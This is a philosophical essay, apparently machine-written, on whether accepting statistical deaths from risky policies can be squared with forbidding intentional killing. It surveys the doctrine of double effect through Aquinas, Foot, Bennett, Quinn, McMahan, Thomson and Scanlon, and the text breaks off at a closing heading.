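# Statistical deaths and intentional killing: can the one be traded against the other, in war and in policy?

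## What is being weighed when small risks are set against deliberate killing?

A statistical death is one that an observer can predict in a large group without knowing who will die. Road builders, drug regulators and employers regularly and knowingly make choices that lead to such deaths, as do commanders who bomb military targets in towns. Few people think that roads or medicines are wrong for this reason, but most think it wrong to kill one innocent person on purpose, even to save several others. "Innocent" here means, roughly, not liable. A person is liable when he has lost, through his own conduct, the right not to be harmed for a particular purpose. A murderous attacker, for example, has lost the right not to be harmed in his victim's defense.

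Public officials, as well as moral philosophers, face the question of whether accepting statistical deaths is consistent with forbidding deliberate killing. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, noted that nobody thinks a man may shoot another because the death is worth $10 million to him and the going estimate of the value of a life is lower. Yet American agencies did put prices on lives when they weighed the costs of safety rules. When she wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency used $5.8 million and the Department of Transportation $2.5 million. The analysts behind these figures insisted that they applied only to statistical lives. Heinzerling thinks the practice denies some people a right that everybody else enjoys. Others argue nearly the opposite, that a society that already gives up lives for money and convenience can hardly refuse to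 give up one life, even deliberately, to save many.

### Intended, foreseen and statistical deaths

An intended death is one that the agent aims at, either as a goal or as a means to a goal. A foreseen death, which philosophers also call a side effect, is one that the agent expects to cause but does not aim at. The usual illustration, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians. Both may expect the same number of deaths with the same certainty. A rough test is to imagine that every civilian somehow survived. The terror bomber's plan would have failed, whereas the tactical bomber would be relieved, because that plan did not depend on their deaths.

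Whether someone intends a death is a separate question from how likely the death is. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), distinguish intending a result from predicting it, risking it and causing it. A person can try to kill and miss, or kill by accident. On their account, intention requires only that the agent believe there is some risk of the result, however slight. A sniper who takes a shot with a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting therefore intends a death that will probably not happen. A regulator, by contrast, may be almost certain that deaths will occur but not intend them.

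"Statistical," by contrast, describes what anyone knows in advance about who will die. A death can be foreseen without being statistical, or the reverse, but the two are easy to confuse because the most common examples, such as road deaths and fatal drug reactions, are both.

| | Victim known beforehand | Victim unknown beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Agent aims at the death | A surgeon kills a healthy patient for his organs | A poisoner puts cyanide in capsules on a shop shelf |
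| Agent expects the death but does not aim at it | A bystander turns a runaway trolley towards one trapped workman | A regulator licenses a chemical that will kill a few users in ten million |

In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a siding where it will kill one. The bystander may know the man on the siding by name and watch him die, so his death is not statistical. But it is foreseen rather than intended, because the five would be just as safe if the siding were empty.

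In the autumn of 1982 somebody laced Tylenol, an American painkiller, with cyanide, and nobody could say which capsules held the poison or who would swallow them. This uncertainty did not calm the public, and Heinzerling suggests that it arguably magnified the response, since people particularly dread random killing.

Companies can produce the same combination. Helmreich and Pritchard, in *Against the Odds*, imagine a bus company called Breakout whose brakes fail only under one unusual mix of temperature, air pressure and humidity. The danger affects at most one ride in 10,000, and safer brakes would cost the company nearly half its profits. At this stage any injuries are foreseen and statistical. Then Breakout buys a car service and learns that customers choose the cars partly because the buses occasionally crash. It keeps the old buses running and hopes for accidents. The company's intention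 has changed, because injuries now serve its business plan, but the brakes, the odds and the likely number of victims are the same. Helmreich and Pritchard conclude that a low probability of harm cannot by itself show that a company is taking due care.

### Ten expected deaths and one chosen victim

Suppose that a government licenses a fuel additive that makes heating cheaper for ten million people and gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying from the fumes. This is a risk imposition, an act that raises other people's probability of harm whether or not harm follows. The number of expected deaths is the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's probability of dying:

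10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

The figure is an average, so the actual toll may be higher or lower. If each person's survival is independent of everyone else's, the chance that all ten million survive is about one in 22,000, and the chance that between five and fifteen die is about nine in ten.

It matters a good deal whether the individual risks are independent. If there were instead a one-in-a-million chance that the whole supply was toxic and would kill everybody, each person's risk would still be one in a million and the expected deaths would still be ten, but the government would almost certainly kill nobody. So "ten expected deaths" can describe either a small toll that is practically guaranteed or a remote chance of catastrophe. The puzzle about statistical deaths concerns the first kind of case.

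There is also some dispute about what the ten deaths are. Heinzerling distinguishes two meanings of "statistical life". It can mean a life that somebody will lose, although nobody knows whose, or only a large number of tiny risks added together. On the second meaning, one can say that the government has done nothing worse to any citizen than impose a one-in-a-million risk. Heinzerling replies that analysts do not think like this, since they adjust their prices for the years of life that a rule would save, and only lives have years. Her point is about regulatory practice, but arithmetic also supports the first meaning, because if ten million people each face an independent risk of that size, some of them will almost certainly die.

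In a standard example known as Transplant, five people will die unless a surgeon kills a healthy patient and gives them the organs. If there were ten people instead of five, the killing would save a net nine lives. Nearly everybody would forbid it, but many people would license the additive, which causes ten deaths and makes heating cheaper.

The two cases differ in more than intention. The surgeon picks out a known person and imposes a near-certain death on him, instead of spreading small risks over millions. He also gives his victim nothing in return, whereas everybody who breathes the fumes pays less for heat. Any of these differences might explain what looks like an inconsistency.

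Changing the example removes most of these differences. Suppose that ten people in a population of ten million will die of a disease, nobody knows which ten, and the authorities can prevent all ten deaths only by killing one person chosen by lot. The scheme replaces each person's one-in-a-million chance of dying of the disease with a one-in-ten-million chance of being chosen. This cuts everybody's risk by nine tenths, and nobody knows the victim beforehand. If a machine both drew the name and did the killing, the officials would never need to learn who it was. The lottery is at least as good as the additive in every respect except aim. Someone who accepts the additive but rejects the lottery therefore cannot be objecting to the size of the risk or to a lack of benefit for those who bear it, and the remaining difference is that the lottery works by killing somebody.

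A case can also remove intention and keep the other differences. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* includes one in which a hazard must go either to Florida, where a man named Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or to California, where each of forty million people will face a small risk of death. Nobody intends either harm, but many people still feel some pull towards protecting Johnson, so knowing who the victim is may matter in itself, or at least seem to.

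### Two directions of trade

Comparisons of statistical deaths with deliberate killing cover two different trades. In one, an agent accepts statistical deaths for the sake of some good but refuses to kill anyone intentionally. This is roughly the ordinary attitude to roads and medicines. In the other, an agent kills intentionally to reduce statistical deaths. The lottery is an invented example of the second trade. Real examples are more likely to come from war, where a government may defend a deliberate killing by saying it expects to prevent more deaths.

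Nobody can avoid imposing some risk of grave harm on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, and that any large enough criminal justice system will eventually imprison an innocent person. A rule against imposing any such risk would forbid almost everything. Defenders of deliberate killing can therefore argue that, since everybody already accepts deaths for the sake of much smaller goods, we should accept one for the sake of ten lives. But this argument also needs the premise that an intended death is no harder to justify than a foreseen one. People who accept the additive and reject the lottery deny that premise, so their critics have to argue for it and cannot simply infer it from the fact that people accept road deaths.

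The trades also differ in what happens when the estimates are wrong. Suppose officials believe that killing one person will remove a one-in-a-million risk from ten million people, saving an expected ten lives. If the true risk is one in a hundred million, the expected saving is a tenth of a life, and the killing takes ten times as many lives as it saves. With the additive, overstating the danger would only have made the officials too cautious. When they kill, the victim's death is certain but the benefit is a forecast, often made by the people who want to go ahead.

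Which trades a person will accept depends largely on their moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. In its simplest form, it requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient if there are no other consequences, and it permits either trade whenever the total result is better. On deontological theories, some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Some deontologists think killing is wrong because of the intention, and others because of the act of causing death or the use of a person's body without consent.

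Absolutism, the strictest kind of deontology, holds that some acts, such as intentionally killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences. An absolutist may permit the additive but can never approve the lottery. Threshold deontology holds that such acts are wrong unless they would avert a large enough harm. Alexander and Moore give the example of a theory that forbids torturing one innocent person to save two others but permits it to save a thousand. A threshold deontologist might therefore reject the lottery when it saves ten people and accept it when it saves ten million.

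### What coherence would require

An inconsistent set of moral views can look quite reasonable one view at a time, so it helps to say what a coherent position would have to do. At a minimum, its rankings should not contradict each other. Consider three claims about the additive:

- It is better that one person die than that ten million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk of death, since the risk will kill about ten.
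- It is better that ten million people each bear that risk than that they all go on paying for expensive heating.
- It is better that ten million people go on paying for expensive heating than that one person die.

Each claim is appealing, but together they form a circle, so anyone who holds all three has to give one up. Some would give up the third and accept aggregation, which means adding up harms or benefits to different people, so that enough small savings can outweigh a death. A deontologist can instead say that his actual belief is that nobody may kill a person to lower heating bills. This is a claim about which acts are permissible and does not rank outcomes, so the circle disappears, though he still has to explain which acts the rule covers.

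A coherent view should also give verdicts that hold up under uncertainty and repetition. A ban on killing does not settle how to treat an act that has a one in a thousand chance of killing somebody. A government that licensed a hundred such additives would expect a thousand deaths, although each licence looked harmless enough to any one citizen. *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, by Seth Lazar, sets out a similar puzzle. Saving a life seems to matter more than averting any number of headaches, yet in a single choice it seems right to accept a small enough risk of death to avert enough headaches. These two judgements become harder to reconcile when the choice recurs many times.

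Finally, a coherent position needs a reason why the two kinds of death differ, because formal consistency is easy to achieve without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on uncertainty shows how to turn even a total ban on knowingly killing an innocent person into a scoring rule. The value of saving lives approaches 100 but never passes it, however many lives are saved, and killing an innocent person scores minus 1,000. An agent who follows this rule will never knowingly kill one person to save others, and his choices will be consistent, but the rule doesn't explain why killing should score so badly.

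A good reason must also give sensible results in the mixed cases. The Tylenol poisoner did not know who his victims would be, but what he did was closer to murder than to licensing an additive, so the difference cannot be only that statistical victims have no names. Nor can it be only that small risks are acceptable, since the lottery is unacceptable even though the risk is small. Intention is the obvious remaining candidate, and the doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to build a principle on it. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect that he may not cause as a means. One condition, which philosophers call proportionality, is that the good he seeks must be great enough to justify the harm.

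## What does the doctrine of double effect say?

Histories of the doctrine usually start with Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian, who asked whether a man may kill someone who attacks him. Augustine had held that a private person may not. Aquinas disagreed, in an article of the *Summa Theologiae* titled *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* He wrote that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker may both save his own life and kill the attacker. If he intends only to save himself, the act is lawful, because an act takes its moral character from what the agent intends. But the force must be in proportion to that end, so a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts wrongly despite his good intention.

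Aquinas held that private persons may not intend to kill, even to save their own lives. He made an exception for soldiers fighting an enemy and officers of the law struggling with robbers, provided they acted for the public good and not from private hatred.

Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas's account of self-defence is the modern doctrine. Vicente Alonso, a Jesuit, argued in a 1937 dissertation that by "intend" Aquinas meant only a person's ultimate aim. On that reading, a defender may deliberately choose the attacker's death as his means of survival, as long as he does not want it for its own sake. The modern doctrine forbids this. Another Jesuit, Joseph Mangan, replied in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) that Aquinas allows officials to intend to kill, but only for the sake of the common good. Because their killing is a means to a further end, Mangan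 concluded that "intend" must cover means as well as ultimate aims.

T. A. Cavanaugh raises a different doubt in *Aquinas's Account of Double Effect* (1995). He argues that Aquinas was asking whether a person may risk an assailant's life, whereas modern writers apply the doctrine to harm that is certain to follow and so is not a risk. On his reading, Aquinas calls a death "outside the intention" when the defender foresees it as one of several normal results, neither inevitable nor a freak accident. A death from hitting a robber with a stick would fit this description, but a death from turning a flame-thrower on him at close range, an example from McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), would not.

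If Cavanaugh is right, Aquinas's article is an awkward precedent for statistical deaths. The fuel additive only puts each person at risk, but it will almost certainly kill somebody. Aquinas was writing about one defender and one attacker, so he did not need to ask which of these facts matters.

### The four conditions and the two bombers

Mangan's formulation is one of the two that philosophers usually quote. It permits an action that has both a good and a bad effect only if the action meets four conditions at once:

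1. The action itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The tactical bomber and the terror bomber illustrate what each condition does. Suppose both fight for a just cause, and each raid will kill 1,000 civilians but shorten the war enough to save 20,000 people.

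| Condition | Tactical bomber | Terror bomber |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself | Passes: attacking an arms factory is an acceptable act of war | Fails, if attacking civilians is wrong in itself |
| Intention | Passes: he aims at the factory and not at anyone's death | Fails: he aims at the deaths, though only as a step towards surrender |
| Means | Passes: losing the factory weakens the enemy whether or not anyone dies | Fails: the enemy gives up because civilians have died |
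| Proportionality | Passes: 20,000 lives against 1,000 | Passes, for the same reason |

Because the numbers are equal, the raids do not differ in proportionality, and a consequentialist would judge them alike. They differ under the doctrine's conditions on intention and means.

Those two conditions usually, but not always, give the same answer. A tactical bomber who hates the townspeople might pick this factory because of who lives beside it. Their deaths contribute nothing to victory, so he meets the condition on means, but he fails the condition on intention because he wants them dead for its own sake. Aquinas's warning against private hatred covers the same fault.

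The condition about the action itself is the least clear of the four. Murphy (2013), in *The Principle of Double Effect*, takes it to concern the type of act, not the bodily movement. Both pilots press the same release button, which is neither good nor bad in itself. He also points out that the doctrine does not establish which types of act are wrong. An absolutist therefore has to defend his ban on intentional killing on other grounds. The doctrine lets him keep the ban without having to condemn every war that kills civilians and every operation on a pregnant woman that causes the fetus's death.

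Real campaigns don't always fit into one column of the table. Di Nucci's *Double Effect & Terror Bombing* quotes a Second World War directive that aimed both to destroy Germany's military and industrial system and to undermine the morale of its people. Under such an order, the same civilian deaths could be a side effect of one aim and a means to the other.

### Why a good intention is not enough

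Under the doctrine of double effect, an unintended harm is permissible only if it is also proportionate to the good sought. Alison McIntyre argues against the common belief that being unintended is enough, using an example in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the doctrine. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could truthfully say he meant only to relieve the pain. He would still have acted appallingly, because relief from kidney stones does not justify a patient's death.

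He also fails to look for a less harmful treatment. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, the other standard source for the conditions, states that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. In 1977 the political theorist Michael Walzer went further, arguing that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. A pilot might have to fly lower to aim better, or bomb at night when the factory is empty. Aquinas made a similar point in his next article, on killing by chance: a man who causes a death in the course of a lawful occupation is guilty of it only if he did not take due care.

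The tactical bomber's good marks in the table were therefore provisional. McIntyre observes that philosophers who use him as their example of permissible killing never mention warning the civilians or moving them away, although the law of war requires attackers to take precautions. She and other critics also find the proportionality condition too vague, because it requires a good enough reason without explaining what would count as one. They argue that once someone spells out when a commander may endanger civilians, those rules justify the raid and the doctrine adds little. This is a fair objection to the claim that the doctrine is sufficient by itself, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that a reason good enough for killing people as a side effect may not be good enough for killing them as a means.

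Peter Cataldo, whom McIntyre cites, lists five considerations that Catholic moralists use in judging proportionality, including how certain the bad effect is. A small risk of death is therefore easier to justify under the traditional doctrine than a certain death.

### What counts as part of the means?

The doctrine assumes that we can tell an agent's means from the side effects of an action. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, showed how hard that can be. In her example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while flood water rises behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they blow him up and then explain that they never wanted to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thought that supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to explain why. If anything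 "very close" to what a person aims at counts as part of the aim, supporters have to say how close it must be.

Jonathan Bennett took the difficulty much further in his Tanner Lectures, published in 1981. He began by refining the test of imagining that every civilian survives. Ask each pilot whether he would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which of his other beliefs change along with that one:

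- If nothing else changes, both pilots fly. The terror bomber still believes that morale will collapse, and the tactical bomber still believes that the factory will burn.
- If every causally connected belief changes, both stay at home. The tactical bomber thinks the factory cannot be destroyed without killing its neighbors, so a raid that killed nobody would be one that had missed.
- If only his beliefs about the results of the deaths change, the pilots part company. The terror bomber no longer expects a surrender, while the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory.

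Bennett accepted the last version as the best account of what it is to intend something as a means. But he could not see why such a fine difference should matter morally, and he also argued that, if the test is applied strictly, the terror bomber does not intend the civilians' deaths either.

His argument starts with a politician who breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December. The politician knows that the union will never recover, but he needs it out of action for only a month, and he would have done the same if he had expected it to flourish again from January. It seems that he intended a month's collapse and merely foresaw the permanent one. Similarly, the terror bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" for long enough that people believe they are dead, and he needs that belief to last until the enemy surrenders. His plan would have worked just as well if the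 civilians could all get up again afterwards. So he foresees their actual deaths but does not intend them, just as the politician foresees but does not intend the end of the union.

Bennett thought this conclusion absurd, and argued that a concept that leads to it from a sensible starting point cannot be part of the foundations of morality. The reasoning applies well beyond bombing. The surgeon in Transplant needs his patient's organs, and would be delighted if the patient could somehow live without them. Very few plans strictly require a death, so if the doctrine condemned only people whose plans do, it would condemn hardly anyone.

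One possible answer is that blowing a man to pieces simply is killing him, so whoever intends the one intends the other. Bennett replied that the same event can be intended under one description and not under another. A man who pulls a trigger may thereby kill his wife, having intended to pull the trigger but not to kill her. Extending the intention to whatever is "close" raises another problem, which McMahan shows with the example of a defender who uses a flame-thrower. If killing civilians is so close to making them seem dead that the bomber must intend both, then killing an attacker is surely just as close to disabling him with a jet of fire. Those who follow Aquinas want to say that the defender intends only to disable, and they can't easily say this while condemning the bomber.

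Chappell, in *What have I done?*, denies that an agent has the final say about what he intends. Other people can normally see what someone means to do, and a man who points a gun at another's head and fires intends to kill him, whatever he tells himself. Chappell draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, who condemned the bombing of Hiroshima and thought it absurd to pick a convenient description of one's act and treat it as all one intended. If that were allowed, Chappell adds, a concentration camp guard could say that he intended only to keep his job by mixing chemicals.

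This is how juries judge intention, and it works for the bomber and the cavers. It helps less in disputed cases, because ordinary judgments about intention may already contain a moral verdict. Joshua Knobe found in experiments, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people are more inclined to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. In McIntyre's example, a man turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many of us are tempted to say that he intended the workman's death, though we wouldn't say so if he had turned the trolley to save five people, and the death plays the same causal part in both cases. If we call a death intended because we think the act wrong, we can't then use the intention to explain why the act is wrong.

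### Quinn's direct and indirect agency

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the problem by looking at what the agent uncontroversially intends for the victims, whether or not he also intends their deaths. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they come to harm through it. In indirect agency, he either intends nothing for them or intends something that does not contribute to the harm.

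The terror bomber may insist that he only wants the civilians to look dead, but he does want his bombs to hit them, and that is what kills them. The cavers want the dynamite to move the fat man, and the surgeon in Transplant wants to cut into his patient. All three are cases of direct agency. The tactical bomber, by contrast, does not need the townspeople to be there to achieve his aim, and the bystander at the trolley switch does not need the man on the side track.

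Quinn's version holds that harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. This is not an absolute ban, so a large enough benefit might justify even terror bombing. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless defend a similar secular doctrine in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, for cases in which some harm is unavoidable and the agent foresees it.

Quinn gave a broadly Kantian reason for the difference. He argued that someone who harms people through direct agency offensively presumes that they are available for his purposes. Bennett later made the opposite claim, in a passage that E-International Relations quotes: killing people as a side effect is in a way worse than treating them as means, because it treats them "as nothing". Reibetanz (1998) objects that a person could perform some of the acts that the doctrine is meant to permit for the same reasons that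 Quinn finds offensive, so his explanation would condemn those acts too. These objections reflect a wider dispute about whether an agent's intention can affect the permissibility of an act at all. McMahan (2009) reports that there is no longer a consensus that it can.

Quinn's definition also gives the wrong result in some cases. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe Jack, who wants to ask Mary for a date in the library but would feel awkward with Sam sitting there. He gets Sam to leave by making up a story about music at the coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack has deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and so contributed to his death, but he is plainly not the sort of killer the doctrine is about.

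One could tighten the definition by requiring the harm to come from the same aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent's purpose. This clears Jack, because Sam's absence served Jack's purpose but the drive killed Sam. But it also clears the terror bomber, because his purpose is served by the civilians seeming dead, and their actual deaths become incidental. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still needs an account of closeness, which he had set out to do without.

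McMahan tests the definition with a risk as small as the one from the fuel additive. A man asks his wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and roll up the car windows, knowing there is a one-in-a-million chance of lightning, and lightning kills the uncle. In a second version, the man stands to inherit and sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will strike him. Quinn's definition puts both requests in the same class, because in each the uncle dies by doing what his nephew wanted. Quinn's safeguard is that direct agency matters only where the act would violate the victim's rights anyway. But this clears the murderous nephew as well as the innocent one, since nobody has a right not to be asked to close a car window.

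In McMahan's own version, direct agency means intending an effect on someone that is bad for that person in itself, that the agent knows to be harmful under another description, or that he believes sufficient to cause significant harm or a high probability of it. The terror bomber believes that bombs landing on civilians are sufficient to kill them, so his agency is direct even though he needs them only to look dead. The greedy nephew intends the exposure to danger itself, while the innocent nephew intends only an errand, and its risk is far from high.

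McMahan adds that facts such as the victim's consent, duty or guilt cancel the usual objection to direct agency. A court may therefore summon people for jury service, although this restricts their liberty. A woman may use a flame-thrower on a guilty attacker because he is liable, whether she intends to kill him or only to disable him. This seems the more natural explanation of self-defense, but accepting it means giving up the one Aquinas gave.

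The reference to a high probability matters for statistical deaths. Suppose that a health service vaccinates ten million people to stop an epidemic, and the vaccine causes a fatal reaction in one person in a million. The service deliberately involves all ten million in its plan, and about ten of them will die as a result. On McMahan's definition this is not direct agency, because the risk to each person is tiny. Most people would want that verdict, but he reaches it only by considering the patients one at a time. Anyone who thinks that the near-certainty of about ten deaths is morally relevant will have to account for it under proportionality.

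### Risky rescues

McIntyre's remaining objection concerns people who endanger others in order to save them, such as a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise certainly die, or a parent who throws a child from a burning building. Defenders of the doctrine, including Anscombe, have used cases like the operation to illustrate it, because the surgeon foresees that the patient may die but does not intend it.

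McIntyre grants that the surgeon does not intend the patient's death, but argues that the surgeon does intend to impose a risk of death. If the operation kills three patients in ten, the surgeon chooses it because the patient would otherwise certainly die, and she tries to save him by exposing him to that lower risk. The risk is therefore part of her means, not a side effect. Since everyone agrees that the surgeon may operate, something other than the doctrine must explain why.

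Bennett's test suggests a reply. The surgeon would have been even keener to operate if she had believed the operation to be perfectly safe, so the danger does not motivate her as civilian deaths motivate the terror bomber. She intends to cut out the tumor. This seems to be a good defense of the traditional doctrine, but it doesn't help Quinn's. The surgeon deliberately involves the patient in an operation, and if he dies, the operation kills him, so by Quinn's definition hers is harmful direct agency. Defenders of Quinn's version need to add that the patient consents, or that the act is for the patient's own benefit.

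A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades raises the same problem more sharply. Defenders of the doctrine have traditionally held that he foresees his death without intending it. Shelly Kagan pointed out that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm as a means of saving the others. The soldier's body shields the others in the same way in both cases. The difference is that the hero chose to use himself, which is again a matter of consent and not of what anyone intends as a means.

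These cases do not support the lottery, even though, like the operation, it lowers the risk of everybody who takes part, and they might all agree to it beforehand. The lottery succeeds only if somebody dies, whereas a surgeon whose patient dies has failed in what she set out to do.

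## Can an intention make an otherwise permissible act wrong?

The doctrine of double effect assumes that an agent's intention can change what he may do. Consequentialists reject this, and so do some philosophers who agree with the doctrine's defenders that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for his organs. The second group's objections are harder for the defenders to dismiss, because the two sides share most of their moral views.

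### The pilot who asks for advice

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot in a just war who has been ordered to bomb a town containing a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks us whether he may. A believer in double effect apparently has to answer that he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children to terrify the enemy. Thomson thought this a very odd reply. The pilot needs to think about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he will learn nothing about them by examining his own intentions.

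Thomson suspected that people accept the doctrine because they confuse whether an act is permissible with whether doing it shows that someone is a bad person. In one of her examples, Alfred wants his sick wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson argued that he may give it to her, since she needs it to live, though he would be gravely at fault for doing so. The example does not isolate the effect of his intention, because he is also mistaken about the facts. Given what he believes, he should not give her the bottle, whatever his reason.

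T. M. Scanlon uses a better case of Thomson's in his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), a symposium with Jonathan Dancy. A dying patient in great pain asks for the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and is pleased at the thought of his death. The doctor's attitude is a serious fault, but it would be strange to make the patient wait in pain until a kinder doctor came on duty.

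One reply keeps the doctrine of double effect but does not make permissibility depend on the agent's actual intentions. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, distinguished between a type of act and one person's doing of it. Delaney (2015), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, explains that on this proposal an act is permissible if some agent could have done it while causing the harm only as a side effect of a good enough end, whether or not the actual agent had such a plan. On this view, we should ask whether anyone could justify the raid without relying on the children's deaths. If destroying the factory is important enough, the pilot may fly, and flying out of hatred makes him a bad man but does not make his act wrong. Delaney reasonably wonders whether this is still the same doctrine or a different principle.

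### Scanlon's alternative

Scanlon's own explanation is that we use moral principles in two ways, to decide what to do and to criticize how somebody else decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise to make more money. We may say afterward that he was wrong to put profit first. But the act was wrong because he had promised, and breaking the promise out of laziness would have been wrong too.

Scanlon treats terror bombing similarly. War gives soldiers a limited exemption from the ordinary ban on killing. They may use deadly force against a military objective if they take care to spare civilians and the expected civilian deaths are in proportion to the objective's importance. A raid on a munitions plant can meet these conditions, but a raid on civilians alone cannot, even if it would shorten the war. So the terror raid is wrong because it lacks a justification, whatever the pilot intends. If one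 raid would both destroy a plant and break civilian morale, Scanlon thinks it is permissible if and only if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. FitzPatrick's version of double effect leads to the same conclusion.

The harder cases for Scanlon are those in which agents seem to do the same thing with different plans. Suppose a hospital has enough of a drug to save either one very sick patient or five others. It may give the drug to the five. Now suppose the five need organs instead, and the staff could withhold the drug from the one patient, let him die and use his organs. Everyone with whom Scanlon discussed this thought it impermissible, although the staff merely withhold a drug in both cases. The obvious explanation is that they intend the patient's death in the second case.

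Scanlon proposes instead that the duty to treat a patient has an exception when others need the same scarce drug, but not when others would benefit from the patient's death. Allowing the second exception would make everyone's body a common resource, and he thinks people could reasonably reject a principle that did this.

He accepts that intentions sometimes matter. If you are telling a friend about your plans to run for office, and she intends to run for the same post, she should not let you go on. But he argues that the basic wrong here is that she lets you confide in her on a false assumption.

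In *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Moschella (2023) asks why, on Scanlon's account, force in war should be limited to military targets if killing civilians would end the war sooner. She suspects that Scanlon has tailored his rule to fit the two bombers, and argues that he must justify it without mentioning intention before he can claim that intention is irrelevant. One answer, suggested by Scanlon's remark about bodies, is that a government has no more claim to use civilians' deaths as a means of persuasion than a surgeon has to use a patient's organs. This is plausible, but it is very close to the idea that we may not use people as means, which many defenders of double effect regard as the point of their doctrine.

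Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, concludes that Scanlon's criticism succeeds only against an absolutist version of the doctrine, in which intention is the fundamental test of permissibility. Scanlon's critics mostly defend milder versions, so he and they are partly arguing about different things. But the milder versions face a similar objection. If an intended death needs a stronger justification than a foreseen one, as Quinn held, Thomson's pilot would have to examine his intentions to find out how many lives the raid must save. That seems as odd as examining them to find out whether he may fly at all.

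### If people have rights, does intention matter?

Kershnar and Kelly, in *The Right-Based Criticism of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argue that if people have stringent rights, the doctrine is either false or unimportant. They distinguish two versions. On the strong version, an act is right if and only if it brings about a desirable result and the agent does not intentionally infringe a moral norm. The weak version is only that, other things being equal, infringing a norm intentionally is worse than infringing it foreseeably.

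They next argue that the norms in question are rights. We may harm people intentionally if they consent or are liable, which suggests that the doctrine is about harm to which the victim has a right to object. But if I have a right over my body, you infringe it by running me over, whether or not you meant to. An unintended infringement can therefore be wrong despite its good results, so the strong version is false. The weak version may be true, but intention would then be a "mere tiebreaker" that seldom matters, because rights will usually have settled whether the act is permissible.

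One of their examples concerns two lifeguards who are driving to rescue five drowning swimmers when they find an unconscious man lying across the road. They can reach the swimmers in time only by driving over him, which will kill him. His death would not help them, so it would be a side effect, but Kershnar and Kelly think the lifeguards must stop. This is a good objection to the strong version. It's also awkward for the traditional doctrine, since five lives against one looks proportionate, and many people would turn a trolley onto one man to save five. Defenders need a difference between the cases other than the one between intended and foreseen deaths, perhaps that turning the trolley redirects an existing danger while driving over the man creates a new one.

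Another counterexample to the doctrine is less convincing. Invaders strap children to their tanks so that the children's heads cover the weak point below the turret, and the defending gunners can shoot more accurately if they aim at the heads. Kershnar and Kelly believe that the gunners may do so and that the doctrine forbids it. But the gunners need the heads only as a mark to aim at, and their plan would work equally well if a child somehow survived the shell. The traditional doctrine can therefore treat the deaths as foreseen but not intended, though Quinn's version, which asks whether the victims' involvement serves the agent's purpose, may not be able to.

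An obvious reply to the rights argument is that rights protect us partly from other people's intentions, so each of us has a right not to figure in their plans in certain ways. Kershnar and Kelly answer that this leads to a regress. The doctrine would forbid intentionally infringing a right, but the right it protects would itself be a right against the intentional infringement of a right, and so on. They add that nobody can have a right to what another person intends unless he owns that person's body or thoughts. Moschella avoids the regress by saying that nobody may intend damage to a basic human good such as life, since we can describe that damage without mentioning rights. The ownership point is also weak, because the law distinguishes murder from other killings partly by the killer's state of mind, and this doesn't imply that the victim owned the killer's thoughts.

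The rights argument also seems to forbid some policies that cause statistical deaths, such as the fuel additive, and its supporters may not welcome that. If foreseen deaths infringe rights just as intended deaths do, a tactical bomber who kills 1,000 civilians infringes 1,000 rights to life, and the additive will probably infringe about ten. Kershnar and Kelly allow very weighty consequences to override a right, but they don't think saving five lives is weighty enough to justify killing one person, and cheaper heating certainly isn't. Their view could permit the additive if everyone consents to it, or if a one-in-a-million risk is too small to infringe anybody's right.

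### Why might it be worse to aim at harm?

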